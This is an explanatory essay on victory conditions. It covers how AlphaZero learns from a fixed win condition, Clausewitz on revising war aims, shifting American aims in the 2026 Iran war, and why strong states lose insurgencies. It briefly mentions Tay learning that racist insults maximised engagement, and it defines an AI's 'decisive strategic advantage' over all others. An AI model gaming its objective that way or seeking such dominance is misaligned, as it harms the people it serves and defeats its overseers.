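# Contested and shifting victory conditions in war and politics

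## What is a win condition, and why do game-playing AIs need one?

A victory condition is whatever a party to a conflict would count as winning. Games have a strict version called a win condition, a rule fixed before play starts that determines which final situations count as a win and for whom. Checkmate wins at chess, and the player with more territory wins at Go. Wars and most political struggles have no such rule. The parties dispute what winning would be and revise it as events unfold, and historians may still argue over who won long afterward. What a state wants from a war, which the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called its "political object", can change during the war.

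In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. According to Plaat (2026) in *Learning to Play*, experts had thought that level of play was at least ten years away. The win made people wonder what else such programs would soon do. If a program can outplay any human at a game of strategy, perhaps it could also outplay generals and statesmen. A common reply is that war has no score for a program to learn from. The strength of that reply depends on how programs use a score to learn.

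### How a program learns from a final result

AlphaGo and its successors relied on reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary. A program, called the agent, is in some state (in chess, the position on the board) and chooses an action (a move), which changes the state. It may then receive a reward, a number that training pushes it to increase. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. A run from a starting state to a final one, such as a game of chess, is an episode. The return is the sum of all rewards up to the end of the episode, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less, and the agent's goal is the policy with the highest expected return. In chess, every reward before the last move is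 zero, so the return is the result of the game.

A clear example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program was given the rules of each game but no human games to study. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, written **p**, and a single number, *v*, that estimates how the game will end. The network's parameters start out random, so its play does too, and training then repeats in a loop.

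1. For each move, the program simulates 800 continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good estimates so far, or that it has seldom tried. The share of simulations that each move attracts gives a new set of probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than the network's first guess.
2. The program picks a move according to **π**, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends.
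3. The rules of the game score the final position: *z* = +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the error *l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**·log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term of the error shrinks as the estimate *v* approaches the game's result. When the network rates a position 0.2, the term is 0.64 if the player to move wins and 1.44 if that player loses. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those from the simulations. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. The improved network then plays the next games.

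In self-play, a system trains by playing against copies of itself. DeepMind (2017) explained that in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, each round of training improves the system a little. This raises the quality of the next round's games, which makes the network more accurate. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so a small improvement shows up at once in the results. AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million such games in about nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generating them. The peer-reviewed paper *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program that human experts had refined for years. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million.

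A single number at the end of a long game gives an AI little to learn from. Suppose that White blunders a rook on move 20, Black blunders a queen on move 45, and White wins. The result doesn't show which of White's moves deserve credit. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and Pignatelli and colleagues explain that it is also hard outside the laboratory because feedback tends to come late, is noisy, and carries little information about its causes, so a lucky result looks much like a deserved one. AlphaZero deals with the problem by training on millions of games, all scored by the same rule. White's position after the lost rook goes into the training data as part of a win, which is misleading, but in other games positions with a missing rook mostly lead to defeat, so the estimate *v* for such positions falls. The simulations then compare the available moves by the estimates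 of the positions they lead to, which is how the final results come to affect the choice of each move.

### What the rule contributes

The first function of a win condition is to end the game so that the AI has a result to learn from; it doesn't include advice on how to play. When games ran past a maximum length, Silver and colleagues stopped them, scoring chess and shogi games as draws and Go games by a fixed procedure called the Tromp-Taylor rules. Human Go players usually agree on which stones are dead before they count, but the Tromp-Taylor rules don't require this.

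The rule also gives each outcome a numerical value, which specifies more than a ranking would. A draw scores 0, halfway between a loss and a win, so the program should be indifferent between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing. A stalemate in war has no such agreed value, and governments choosing between an armistice and another offensive are in effect arguing about how to value one.

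Both players in a game are subject to the same win condition. Chess players want opposite results, but they agree on what checkmate is. Chess is also zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so +1 for White is −1 for Black. A single network can therefore play both sides, because flipping the sign of an estimate for one player gives the estimate for the other. Being zero-sum also gives self-play a rough direction, because whatever helps the learner hurts its opponent, although styles of play can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Most conflicts between states are general-sum, meaning that the sides' interests partly conflict and partly agree. Two countries at war over a border have opposed interests in the border but a common interest in keeping the war short, so flipping the sign of one side's estimate doesn't give the other's.

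Finally, a computer can tell with certainty whether a position is checkmate in a tiny fraction of a second. AlphaZero uses this constantly, because the rules also score any simulated game that reaches its end during step 1. Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020), in *AI and Wargaming*, estimate that one AlphaZero training run costs roughly $250,000 or more. Paying people even one dollar to judge each of the 44 million chess games would have cost $44 million, far more than the machines.

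Goodman and his co-authors wrote for the research laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, which wanted to know whether these methods would work on military wargames, the simulated campaigns that armed forces use to test plans and equipment. Unlike in chess, the two sides may have different win conditions, and these could change during a campaign. A good result also often combines several goals, such as taking a town while keeping casualties and expense down. Designers usually turn this into one number by giving victory points to each feature of the outcome. Goodman and his co-authors warn that if the points are set badly, the AI may behave in unexpected and implausible ways, and that even a reasonable scale can steer it towards strategies its designers already had in mind. A running tally can also mislead, because a commander who accepts losses to seize an important position loses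 points before earning them back. Still, someone has the authority to set a wargame's points scale for both sides, which nobody has in an actual war.

### Contested, shifting and unobservable victory

People who call victory in war "unclear" may mean any of three problems, and each disrupts a different part of the learning loop.

A victory condition is *contested* when people on the same side disagree about what it is. Suppose a cabinet sends its army into a border province. The defence minister wants the enemy's artillery destroyed, and the interior minister wants the refugees back in their homes. A year later the guns are gone but the refugees are still in camps. Only the defence minister thinks they have won, though both agree on the facts. An AI learning from this war would have two scores for the same final position and no way to choose between them.

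A win condition *shifts* when it changes during the struggle. Suppose a country goes to war to reopen a strait to its shipping. The strait is open by the second month, but by then the government has decided that its neighbour must also give up its navy. This can happen even if the ministers are unanimous at every stage. A program trained on the original aim would have learned the value of each position under a rule that no longer holds. Similarly, Silver and colleagues used the same method for chess and shogi but had to train a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game.

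A win condition is *unobservable* when nobody can tell whether a side has met it. Suppose a state stations a garrison on an island to deter an invasion, and for ten years no invasion comes. The garrison may have prevented one, or the neighbour may never have intended to attack. The state's aim never changed and no one disputes it, but whether the garrison succeeded depends on what would have happened without it, which the record does not show. An AI learning from this case would have no reward unless somebody guessed it.

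A real conflict can have all of these problems at once, but they are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Better intelligence might show whether the neighbour had invasion plans, but it would not reconcile the two ministers.

### The argument from the missing score

Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) argues for a popular audience that games can be won, while real situations seldom have so simple a goal. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told the magazine, "Games are a very, very unusual thing." As a cautionary example, he cited Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose objective was to engage people and which learned that racist insults did so best.

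1. AI systems became superhuman at games by learning from a score that was exact and cheap to compute.
2. Wars and most political struggles have no such score.
3. Therefore, skill at games does not show that AI could dominate in war or politics.

Writers on advanced AI usually call the extreme form of dominance *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to get its way against all others combined. The definition includes no rule of victory and no umpire, but it does require the actor to have a settled idea of what it wants, which the quarrelling cabinet lacked.

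The conclusion concerns only what the game results prove, so a person could accept it and still expect AI to dominate for other reasons. The reasoning still has a gap, because it credits the success to the score when games have other features that make them easier for AI. People often mention full information, such as chess players seeing the whole board, but that turned out to matter less than many expected. In January 2017 the program Libratus beat four professionals at a form of poker, where some cards are hidden. Goodman and colleagues also list StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only the ground near their own units, among the games where AI has reached championship level. StarCraft II still has a clear win-or-lose result, which fits the argument well.

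But it also keeps a simulator. The researcher Chelsea Finn told Quanta Magazine that all the famous results came from settings a computer can simulate perfectly, and Goodman and colleagues found that the most impressive ones all required a large number of simulated games. A war has neither a score nor a simulator, so we cannot tell from the game results which of the two a learner would miss more. Even a government that agreed on an exact definition of victory could not fight its war 44 million times. The conclusion still stands, perhaps more firmly than before, but there is less reason to think that the score is what matters.

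The argument could mean that no learner of any design could become superhuman in a field without a score, or only that current methods could not, depending on whether the score was necessary or just convenient.

Human beings are an obvious problem for the strong reading. Diplomats and generals improve with experience, though nobody gives them a score of +1 at the end of a career. A defender can answer that they learn from other signals, such as a superior's approval, a captured town, or their own sense that a negotiation went badly. But if these signals count as scores, war has plenty of them and the second premise fails. If only a fixed external rule counts, then people can become considerably skilled without one, and the defender must explain why *superhuman* skill should be different. The most promising explanation concerns proof. AlphaZero showed its superiority to Stockfish by winning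 155 games and losing 6. Where observers cannot agree who won, they may also be unable to agree who is the better strategist, so a claim of superhuman statecraft would be hard to establish even if it were true.

The weak reading is easier to defend but will not hold for as long, since it is a claim about the methods of a particular time. It is plainly right about AlphaZero, which cannot take a training step without a result to compare with its estimate. It is less plainly right about systems that learn their reward from human judgements or take their goals from written instructions. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, writing about AI in war, instead place the limit in the human judgement that decides which outcomes are worth wanting. Even if a machine were excellent at predicting the results of each course of action, the two ministers would still have to settle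 which result to call a victory.

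## Why do war aims change while a war is being fought?

Clausewitz, in *On War*, treated changes in war aims as normal. Events alter the sacrifices a war seems likely to require and what it seems likely to achieve, and he thought a sensible government would adjust its aims in response. Such a change can still make a government look confused or dishonest.

### What a state wants and what its army does

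Book I of Clausewitz's *On War* opens with war in the abstract, a duel on a large scale in which each side uses force to make the other do its will. Because an enemy who can still fight might disarm its opponent, each side has to aim at disarming the other completely. Each also has to match the other's effort, which pushes both towards unlimited violence. Real wars usually stop well short of this. The countries involved have usually known each other for years and can guess how far their opponent will go. Fighting takes months, so a government can hold forces back and see what happens. Defeat is seldom final, since the loser may expect to recover through later politics.

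Once neither side has to go to the limit, Clausewitz argued, the political object, meaning what the state wants from the war, determines how far to go. This is part of what he meant by calling war a continuation of policy by other means. The military aim is what the armed forces try to achieve to serve the political object. For example, a government whose political object is fishing rights around an island may give its navy the military aim of occupying the island, then hand it back in exchange for the rights.

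A single battle is the part of war most like a game, because both armies want to win it and a victory for one rules out a victory for the other. Clausewitz called this polarity, and game theorists would now call it zero-sum, but he saw limits to it. Suppose that army A would do better to attack in four weeks than today. Army B would then rather be attacked today than in four weeks. It doesn't follow that B should itself attack today, because Clausewitz held that defending is easier than attacking. Both armies may therefore have good reason to wait. The interests of the two governments are even further from being exact opposites.

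### When to give up an aim

In the abstract, a war ends when one side can no longer fight. Book I, Chapter 2 of Clausewitz's *On War* divides this into destroying the enemy's forces, conquering the country and subduing the enemy's will, which means getting the government to sign a peace or the people to submit. Clausewitz warned that war can break out again even in a fully occupied country, and observed that states often make peace long before either of them is disarmed.

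Clausewitz argued in *On War* that states may make peace before they are defeated because success has come to look improbable or to require too much sacrifice. The value of the political object determines how much a state should sacrifice for it, and for how long. When the required sacrifice exceeds that value, the state must give the object up. He explained changes in war aims in the same way. "The original political views in the course of the War change very much", he wrote, and may end up totally different, because they depend on results so far and on what seems likely to happen next.

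Clausewitz gave no formula, and he approved of Napoleon's remark that such problems would have daunted Newton. Still, the core of his rule fits on one line. For each aim *a* that a government could pursue from now on,

N(*a*) = p(*a*) × V(*a*) − C(*a*)

Here V is the value of achieving the aim, p is the chance of achieving it, and C is the further cost of trying. The government should pursue the aim with the highest N, and make peace if no aim is better than the terms it could get today.

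Suppose that a country invades its neighbour to take a province worth 100 to it, in whatever units the cabinet uses to compare gains with losses. A river town in the province would be worth 40 on its own. The general staff expects to lose 30 in taking the whole province. After six months the army has lost 20 and holds only a third of the province, including the town. At that rate, taking the rest would mean losing another 40, and the staff now puts the chance of success at one half. For simplicity, suppose also that the country gains nothing if the attempt fails or if it makes peace today.

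| Aim from now on | Value | N at the outset | N after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the whole province | 100 | 0.7 × 100 − 30 = 40 | 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 |
| Take and keep only the town | 40 | 0.9 × 40 − 10 = 26 | 0.8 × 40 − 8 = 24 |
| Make peace and go home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The setback has made the town the best aim. If the position worsens again, so that the army has an even chance of keeping the town at a further cost of 25, the town's N falls to −5 and the army should go home.

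The value column never changed, because the cabinet wanted the province as much after six months as before. Only its estimates changed. Similarly, a chess program that has lost its queen will favour moves that lead to a draw, although the rules still score a win at +1. So a war aim can change while the underlying win condition stays fixed. A program with a settled value for every outcome could in principle handle that, but a change in the values themselves is harder to handle. Clausewitz's explanation mostly concerns estimates, but a war can also lead a government to want new things.

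The enemy is making the same comparison, and each side can try to make continued fighting look worse to the other. A limited victory that shakes the enemy's confidence lowers the enemy's p, and so does breaking up an alliance. Devastating territory raises the enemy's C, as does prolonging the war. A long war can suit the weaker side, because resisting is a smaller task than conquering. Clausewitz gives the example of Frederick the Great, who was never strong enough to overthrow Austria but conserved his forces through the Seven Years' War until the powers allied against him saw that the war required far greater sacrifices than they had expected, and made peace. When both sides have some reason to stop, the terms favour whichever is less eager to do so. Formal models of bargaining in war later made this comparison precise.

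Book VIII of Clausewitz's *On War* divides wars by their aims. The unlimited aim is to overthrow the enemy, which requires great superiority or great daring, as well as a blow at whatever the enemy's resistance depends on, often its main army. *Ends in War More Precisely Defined*, a chapter of that book, illustrates this with Napoleon's 1805 campaign. Before the battle of Austerlitz, the French held Vienna and two-thirds of the Austrian lands but could not get a peace. After it, Austria made peace even though Hungary was still intact. A state that lacks the means for such a blow can take part of the enemy's territory, or it can defend its own and wait for better times, which makes sense only if time is on its side. In mid-war, a state may drop from overthrow to a limited aim, just as it may settle for a town instead of a province.

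Scholars treat Book VIII of *On War* with some caution. Bassford (2023) argues in a working paper that Clausewitz had long abandoned the term "absolute war", which appears only in the first half of Book VIII. The rule in Book I does not depend on the term.

### Should past losses count?

Clausewitz wanted governments to weigh the effort "already made, and further required", but the formula above includes only the further effort. Economists call it a sunk-cost error to let past spending decide a choice, because no choice can recover it. Subtracting the 20 already spent from every row of the table gives −10 for the province, 4 for the town and −20 for going home, which leaves the order of the options and the gaps between them unchanged.

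Taken literally, Clausewitz's wording would lead a government to quit too early, the opposite of the familiar error of fighting on because it has already lost so many soldiers. Suppose the war had already cost 30 instead of 20, with everything else unchanged. Keeping the town would still offer an expected gain of 32 for a further cost of 8. A government that compared the total cost of 38 with the expected gain of 32 would quit and forgo a net gain of 24.

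On a better reading of the passage, past losses matter because they change p or C. They are evidence about future losses. The staff in the example estimated a further cost of 40 from what the first third of the province had cost, and Frederick's enemies learned from seven years of spending that their first estimates had been wrong. Losses also use up men and weapons that a country cannot replace quickly, so the next offensive costs more than the last or has less chance of success. When Clausewitz restates the rule a few lines later, he mentions only the probability of future success and the required outlay, which suggests that he had the forward-looking comparison in mind.

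An appeal to the dead is harder to justify. A minister may argue that quitting would dishonour them or teach enemies that the country gives up easily. The effect on enemies is a future consequence and should be counted if it is real. Honour might count too, but a government that adds to V whenever C rises will never find a reason to stop.

### American aims in the Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. President Donald Trump expected the campaign to last four to five weeks, but in December the war was in its tenth month. In the video announcing the attack, he promised to destroy Iran's missiles and missile industry, annihilate its navy, stop its allied militias from destabilising the region, and keep it from ever getting a nuclear weapon. He also told Iranians to take over their government when the bombing ended (full text of the video in Fortune,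 *Trump urges Iranians to 'take over your government'*, 2026).

The Trump administration maintains that its aims never changed. The White House's *President Trump’s Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026), published on 1 April, collects more than thirty statements that officials made in March. Most of them include some of the same four aims, which concern Iran's missiles, navy, militias and nuclear weapons.

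Preventing Iran from getting a nuclear weapon has been the steadiest of these aims. Vice President JD Vance called it the president's primary objective on 2 March, and Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (2026) described it as the only objective that had stayed constant through the first six months. The early bombing matched this aim less well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that after more than three days and a thousand airstrikes, the attackers had largely left Iran's main nuclear sites alone, having badly damaged them in June 2025. *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (Price, 2026), an Associated Press review of each objective, put Iran's remaining enriched uranium at about 440 kilograms, believed to lie under three bombed sites. Iran agreed in June to dilute its highly enriched uranium, but the talks soon broke down.

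The American aim for Iran's missiles became more modest. In February Trump promised to destroy them, but by 30 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio was describing the objective as severely reducing Iran's ability to launch them. Trump claimed in late March that 90% of missiles and launchers were gone, and in mid-May he said 82% of the missiles had been destroyed. American forces were still striking launch sites in July. Rubio's list of 30 March also adds the air force to Trump's list of 2 March and leaves out the militias, though Rubio presented his list as what had been the objective from the beginning.

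Statements about the regime varied most. Vance said on 2 March that whatever happened to it was incidental. On 6 March Trump demanded "unconditional surrender", apparently a major expansion of American aims, according to Space War's *Trump says only 'unconditional surrender' of Iran will end war* (2026). The White House collection omits both that demand and the February appeal to Iranians. By 24 November Trump was saying he had never been for or against regime change and that it "was never a criteria", according to JNS's *Trump says Iran war funded through January, regime change not his goal* (2026). On 1 December he said he was not seeking a change of leadership but that it would be fine if it happened.

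Reopening the Strait of Hormuz was not an original objective, because ships used it freely before the war. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through it. Iran largely closed it after the attack, which raised fuel prices in the United States. The closure looks much like the way Clausewitz advised a weaker side to raise the price of success. In early March General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, already cited movement through the strait as a reason for striking Iran's navy. In April Trump made its reopening a condition for ending the war, and by late August Price counted it among the main goals.

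Reopening the strait was a large gain compared with conditions in August, but no gain compared with conditions the day before the war. The gain since August could justify an effort to reopen it, so a government can sensibly adopt such an aim in mid-war, but achieving it would not help to show that starting the war was worthwhile.

Trump has repeatedly declared success. On 7 April he wrote that the United States had met and exceeded all its military objectives. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum calling for an immediate end to hostilities, a reopened strait and 60 days of talks towards a nuclear deal, and Trump said it achieved everything he had set out to do. On 8 July, after the settlement collapsed, he said he no longer wanted to deal with Iran, and on 19 August he announced a campaign of economic warfare. ETV Bharat's *With Shifting Iran Rhetoric Following US Elections,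 Trump Leaves Mideast In Limbo* (2026) reported that after his party lost the November midterm elections, he called the war militarily "effectively over" and then said he no longer needed a deal. On 24 November he spoke of a "total win".

On 1 December, Trump said he wanted a long-term end to the war but no agreement of any kind, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran* (2026). A few days earlier, Gulf News' *Trump says Iran regime change ‘probably doable’, but what is his endgame?* had reported that the American naval blockade was still in place and that Iran was considering military action to break it. By Clausewitz's standard the war was not over, since nobody had signed a peace and Iran had not submitted.

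Critics saw confusion from the start. *Trump's flip-flopping gives juice to critics* (Madhani, 2026) quoted Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, as saying that the administration had no plan or timeline, and so no exit strategy. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who had broadly supported the campaign, also complained that there was apparently no joint plan for ending it. In March, *Trump's Iran war messaging is all over the map* (Axios, 2026) cited a Reuters-Ipsos poll in which 33% of 1,021 respondents thought Trump had clearly explained the mission's purpose.

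### Telling revision from excuse

A leader can usually claim to be following Clausewitz's rule, because almost any change of aim fits some change in estimates. The aims may instead have drifted without anyone deciding to change them, or the leader may have picked whichever aim makes the present result look like success. Outsiders cannot see the estimates, but they can look for other evidence of why the aims changed.

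One useful check is whether an event before the change would have moved p or C in the right direction. The turn to economic pressure in August passes this check. The June memorandum had failed, and American stocks of key weapons had fallen, which made further strikes harder to sustain. The United States was also getting more oil out through the strait, which made waiting easier. The demand for unconditional surrender fits less well. According to Oman Observer's *Trump demands 'unconditional surrender' by Iran* (2026), Iran had shown no public interest in surrendering and had widened the war to Arab states that host American bases. A defender of the demand could point out that Iran was launching fewer missile and drone attacks.

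A real revision of war aims should also change what a government does. In August the administration moved its main effort from bombing to blockade and sanctions. No comparable change followed Rubio's softer wording on missiles. Two days after he used it, Trump announced that strikes would intensify over the next few weeks, according to *Trump*, an official account of the speech by Lopez. Lowering the standard for success while increasing the effort looks more like an excuse than a revision.

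Candour also matters. A government that has changed its aims for good reasons can name the old aim, the new one and what it learned in between. The White House instead called its objectives "clear and unwavering", which made it hard to use Clausewitz's defence that a government may wisely revise its aims. It has a better defence on regime change. Trump told Iranians to overthrow their rulers but did not list this as a task for American forces, so he may have been stating a hope rather than an aim. That reading fits the February speech, but it is hard to reconcile with the insistence that there would be no deal except unconditional surrender.

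Public statements are also moves in a negotiation. A president who wants good terms has a reason to say that he needs no deal, and one diplomat told ETV Bharat in November that neither the mediators nor the Iranians could tell whether Trump had given up on an agreement or was posturing. Internal estimates would help to distinguish a real change of aim from posturing, but governments rarely publish them during a war. A record made before the war would help more if it set out what the government wanted and what would lead it to settle for less. Clausewitz held in Book VIII that nobody in his senses should start a war without first deciding what he means to achieve by it. A government can follow that advice and still change its aim later, and others can then compare the new aim with the original.

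## How can a side win the battles and lose the war?

A government can keep its aim fixed, win nearly every battle and still not get what it fought for. Tactics is how a side fights battles, and strategy is its plan for using armed forces to reach an objective. Tactical success leads to strategic success only if the enemy reacts to its defeats as the planners expected. In Vietnam, American planners expected the North to stop supporting the guerrillas in the South once it had lost enough men. Arreguín-Toft (2001) argues in *How the Weak Win Wars* that American forces had beaten the North militarily by 1969. The war went on for four more years, and the United States left without securing the independent, non-communist South Vietnam it had fought for.

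### The Tet Offensive

On 30 and 31 January 1968, during Tet, the Vietnamese new year holiday, tens of thousands of Communist troops attacked more than a hundred cities, towns and bases across South Vietnam. Most belonged to the Viet Cong, the southern guerrilla movement, and the rest to North Vietnam's regular army. Communist leaders hoped that people in the cities would rise up against the South Vietnamese government, but hardly anyone did. American and South Vietnamese troops retook most places within days, although the fighting lasted about two weeks in Saigon and more than three in the old capital, Huế. The attackers lost far more men than the defenders and held none of the cities in the end.

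Many Americans nevertheless took Tet as a sign that their side was losing. In late 1967 the administration had campaigned to persuade the public that the war was going well, and just before the attacks General William Westmoreland, the American commander, declared the enemy's hopes "bankrupt". An enemy that could attack the American embassy in Saigon was not close to collapse, whatever its losses. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, called the offensive a major strategic defeat for the United States. He argued that it led President Lyndon Johnson not to seek another term, and that the government for the first time refused a military request for more troops, in this case another 200,000.

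Historians dispute parts of this account. HistoryNet's review of Edwin Moïse's *The Myths of Tet* (2017) called the usual story broadly correct but wrong in key respects. Johnson kept trying to win until he left office in January 1969, although many writers have claimed that he gave up after Tet. He refused the large request for reinforcements, but he sent smaller ones and stepped up the air war. The Communists launched two more waves of attacks in 1968, which casts doubt on the claim in some histories that the offensive had wiped out the Viet Cong by the spring. The three waves together killed well over 20,000 American and South Vietnamese soldiers. But North Vietnamese regulars did a growing share of this fighting, so the Viet Cong may still have suffered badly.

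Mark Bowden's *Huế 1968* presents the battle for that city as the moment when Americans stopped debating how to win and began debating how to leave. *The Fallacy of "The Turning Point"*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, calls the book vivid but flawed, another product of the long search for a decisive battle. The Washington Times (2010) praised James Robbins's *This Time We Win* for challenging the belief that Tet was an enemy triumph. If Johnson went on fighting as hard as before, Tet is a poor example of one battle reversing a war, though still a good example of an army gaining politically from a battle it lost.

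### Unequal stakes

Mack starts from the fact that insurgents in a poor country cannot invade the great power they are fighting. If the great power loses an army, it can always raise another, so the insurgents can succeed only by making it unwilling to. The war is total for the insurgents, because a foreign army is in their country, but limited for the great power, which has many other demands on its money and attention. At the height of the Vietnam War, American troops there made up only about a quarter of one per cent of the American population, and Mack thought politics, rather than a shortage of men, kept the number from going much higher.

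France lost two wars in this way. In 1954 the Vietminh, the Vietnamese independence movement, destroyed a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Only 3% of the French troops in Indochina were involved, but the defeat made the government unwilling to continue the war. In Algeria, the French army crushed the rebel network in the city of Algiers in 1957, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. France still left Algeria within about five years. The army's use of torture had helped turn French opinion against the war, although Mack thought the war's toll on France itself mattered more. He quoted Henry Kissinger's 1969 summary: "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose."

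Mack's argument shows how a side can lose despite a very favourable exchange ratio, meaning the number of enemies it kills for each soldier it loses. Suppose that a large country is fighting insurgents abroad and kills ten of them for every soldier it loses. Its public will accept 50,000 dead before insisting on withdrawal, but the insurgents will accept a million. When the large country has lost 50,000 soldiers, the insurgents have lost 500,000, only half of what they will bear, so the large country goes home first. If *r* is the exchange ratio and T is the number of deaths a side will tolerate, the large country outlasts the insurgents only if

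*r* > T(insurgents) / T(large country)

In this case the threshold is 20. If better fighting raised the ratio from 10 to 15, another 250,000 insurgents would die, but the large country would still withdraw. At a ratio of 25, the insurgents would reach their limit when the large country had lost 40,000, and the large country would win. Its generals might see their ratio improve every year without knowing whether they were close to the threshold, because nobody can observe either side's tolerance until one of them gives up.

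Fighting can also change the tolerances. In Vietnam, American bombing led many northerners who disliked Communist rule to join the resistance. If the bombing that raised the ratio to 25 also raised the insurgents' tolerance to 1.3 million, the threshold would rise to 26 and the large country would still lose. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, concluded in 1967 that reaching North Vietnam's breaking point would mean something close to genocide.

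The large country's tolerance can change too. A Hoover Institution essay on the historian Mark Moyar's work argues that Americans turned against the war because they were tired of policies that could not win it, and would have accepted heavy losses for victory. If so, T(large country) depends partly on whether people at home think they are winning. Better tactics could then both reduce losses and make the public more patient. The optimism campaign of 1967 was meant to make the public more patient by persuading it that the war was going well, but Tet made that hard to believe.

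### Mismatched strategies

Arreguín-Toft agrees that opposition at home drove the United States out of Vietnam, but he doubts that strong states lose because they have less at stake. Strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain fought the Boer republics of southern Africa in 1899 partly because it believed that holding the Cape protected the sea route to India. Unequal stakes also fail to explain why some lopsided wars end quickly, or why weak sides have won more often over time.

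He looks instead at how the two sides' strategies fit together. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's ability to fight, by destroying its army or taking places it needs. An indirect strategy attacks its will to go on. The weaker side does this by guerrilla warfare, and the stronger by what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, including attacks on civilians and bombing that accepts their deaths without military benefit. He predicts the following winners:

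| Strong side's strategy | Weak side fights openly | Weak side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the enemy's army | Strong side, quickly | Weak side, slowly |
| Uses barbarism | Weak side, slowly | Strong side |

When both sides use the same kind of strategy, nothing protects the weak side from the strong side's superior power. When their strategies differ, the war takes longer than the strong side's public expected, and its government must escalate or look incompetent. Mack had already linked trouble at home to the lack of a quick victory, so the two theories overlap. They disagree about whether a war must drag on before low commitment at home can lose it.

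Even a side above the threshold in the earlier example can lose if the war takes too long. Suppose the large country has a ratio of 25, but the insurgents avoid most battles and lose only 100,000 people a year. They would take ten years to reach their limit of a million. If the large country's public will wait only six years, the country withdraws after losing 24,000 soldiers, fewer than half the number it was prepared to lose.

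Vietnam included all four combinations. American bombing did not make the North stop supporting the war. American troops regularly destroyed the units they met in open battle, so the North shifted more of its effort to guerrilla warfare. Large American sweeps against the guerrillas failed, partly because artillery and air strikes killed civilians and alienated the population. The Phoenix programme, which targeted Viet Cong leaders for capture or killing, badly damaged their organisation. Arreguín-Toft counts it as an American success by barbarism, "albeit barbarism at the mildest end of the violations spectrum".

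### The record since 1800, and how far to trust it

To test the theory, Arreguín-Toft assembled 197 wars fought between 1800 and 1998, mostly from the Correlates of War database. He measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the strong side's figure, since great powers have commitments elsewhere, and kept wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weak side's. The American advantage in Vietnam was about 50 to one. He recorded whether the strong side won and, where the records allowed, whether the two sides' strategies matched.

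Strong sides won 76% of the matched wars, and weak sides won 63% of the mismatched ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Mismatched wars lasted 4.9 years on average and matched ones 2.7. In his 2005 book *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft added the weak side's share of victories by period. The last column below comes from the 2001 article, which covers somewhat fewer wars.

| Period | Wars | Won by the weak side | Mismatched strategies |
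|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% | 22.2% |

Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side, but this makes little difference to the results for wars since 1950. In the article's list, strong sides failed to win 23 of the 44 wars in that period that have a recorded outcome, or 52%. Leaving out four wars without a clear winner (Korea, Kashmir in 1965, Israel and Egypt in 1969–70, and the Chinese–Vietnamese border war of 1985–87) lowers this to 19 of 40, or 48%.

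The cutoff date for judging who won is a bigger problem. The list scores the Tamil rebellion in Sri Lanka against the strong side, with an end date of 1990, but the government destroyed the rebel army in 2009. The book's overall total includes Afghanistan in 2002 and Iraq in 2003, which the table by period leaves out. The percentages for that total add up only if both wars count as wins for the strong side, but the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021. Most of the wars in the list are long over, but the theory matters most for wars in which a long resistance follows a quick victory, and the cutoff date can decide how those are scored.

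The coding of strategies also depends partly on knowledge of the outcome. Arreguín-Toft counts a bombing campaign that accepts civilian deaths as barbarism once damage assessments cast serious doubt on whether it is working, so a coder may have to know that a campaign is failing before classifying it. In the 29 wars where strategies changed, he used the final combination to represent the whole war. A strong side that is failing has a reason to try something else, so the final combination is more likely than earlier ones to have worked. He coded the South African War of 1899–1902 as matched because it ended with the British using concentration camps against Boer guerrillas, although they had first fought the guerrillas by other means.

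The 63% figure rests on 14 victories in 22 mismatched wars, so a few different judgements could change it substantially. Counting the Tamil rebellion as a defeat would reduce it to 59%. Vietnam appears as mismatched in a footnote but as matched in the list at the end of the article. Counting it as mismatched would raise the figure to 15 in 23, or 65%, which slightly strengthens the case for the theory.

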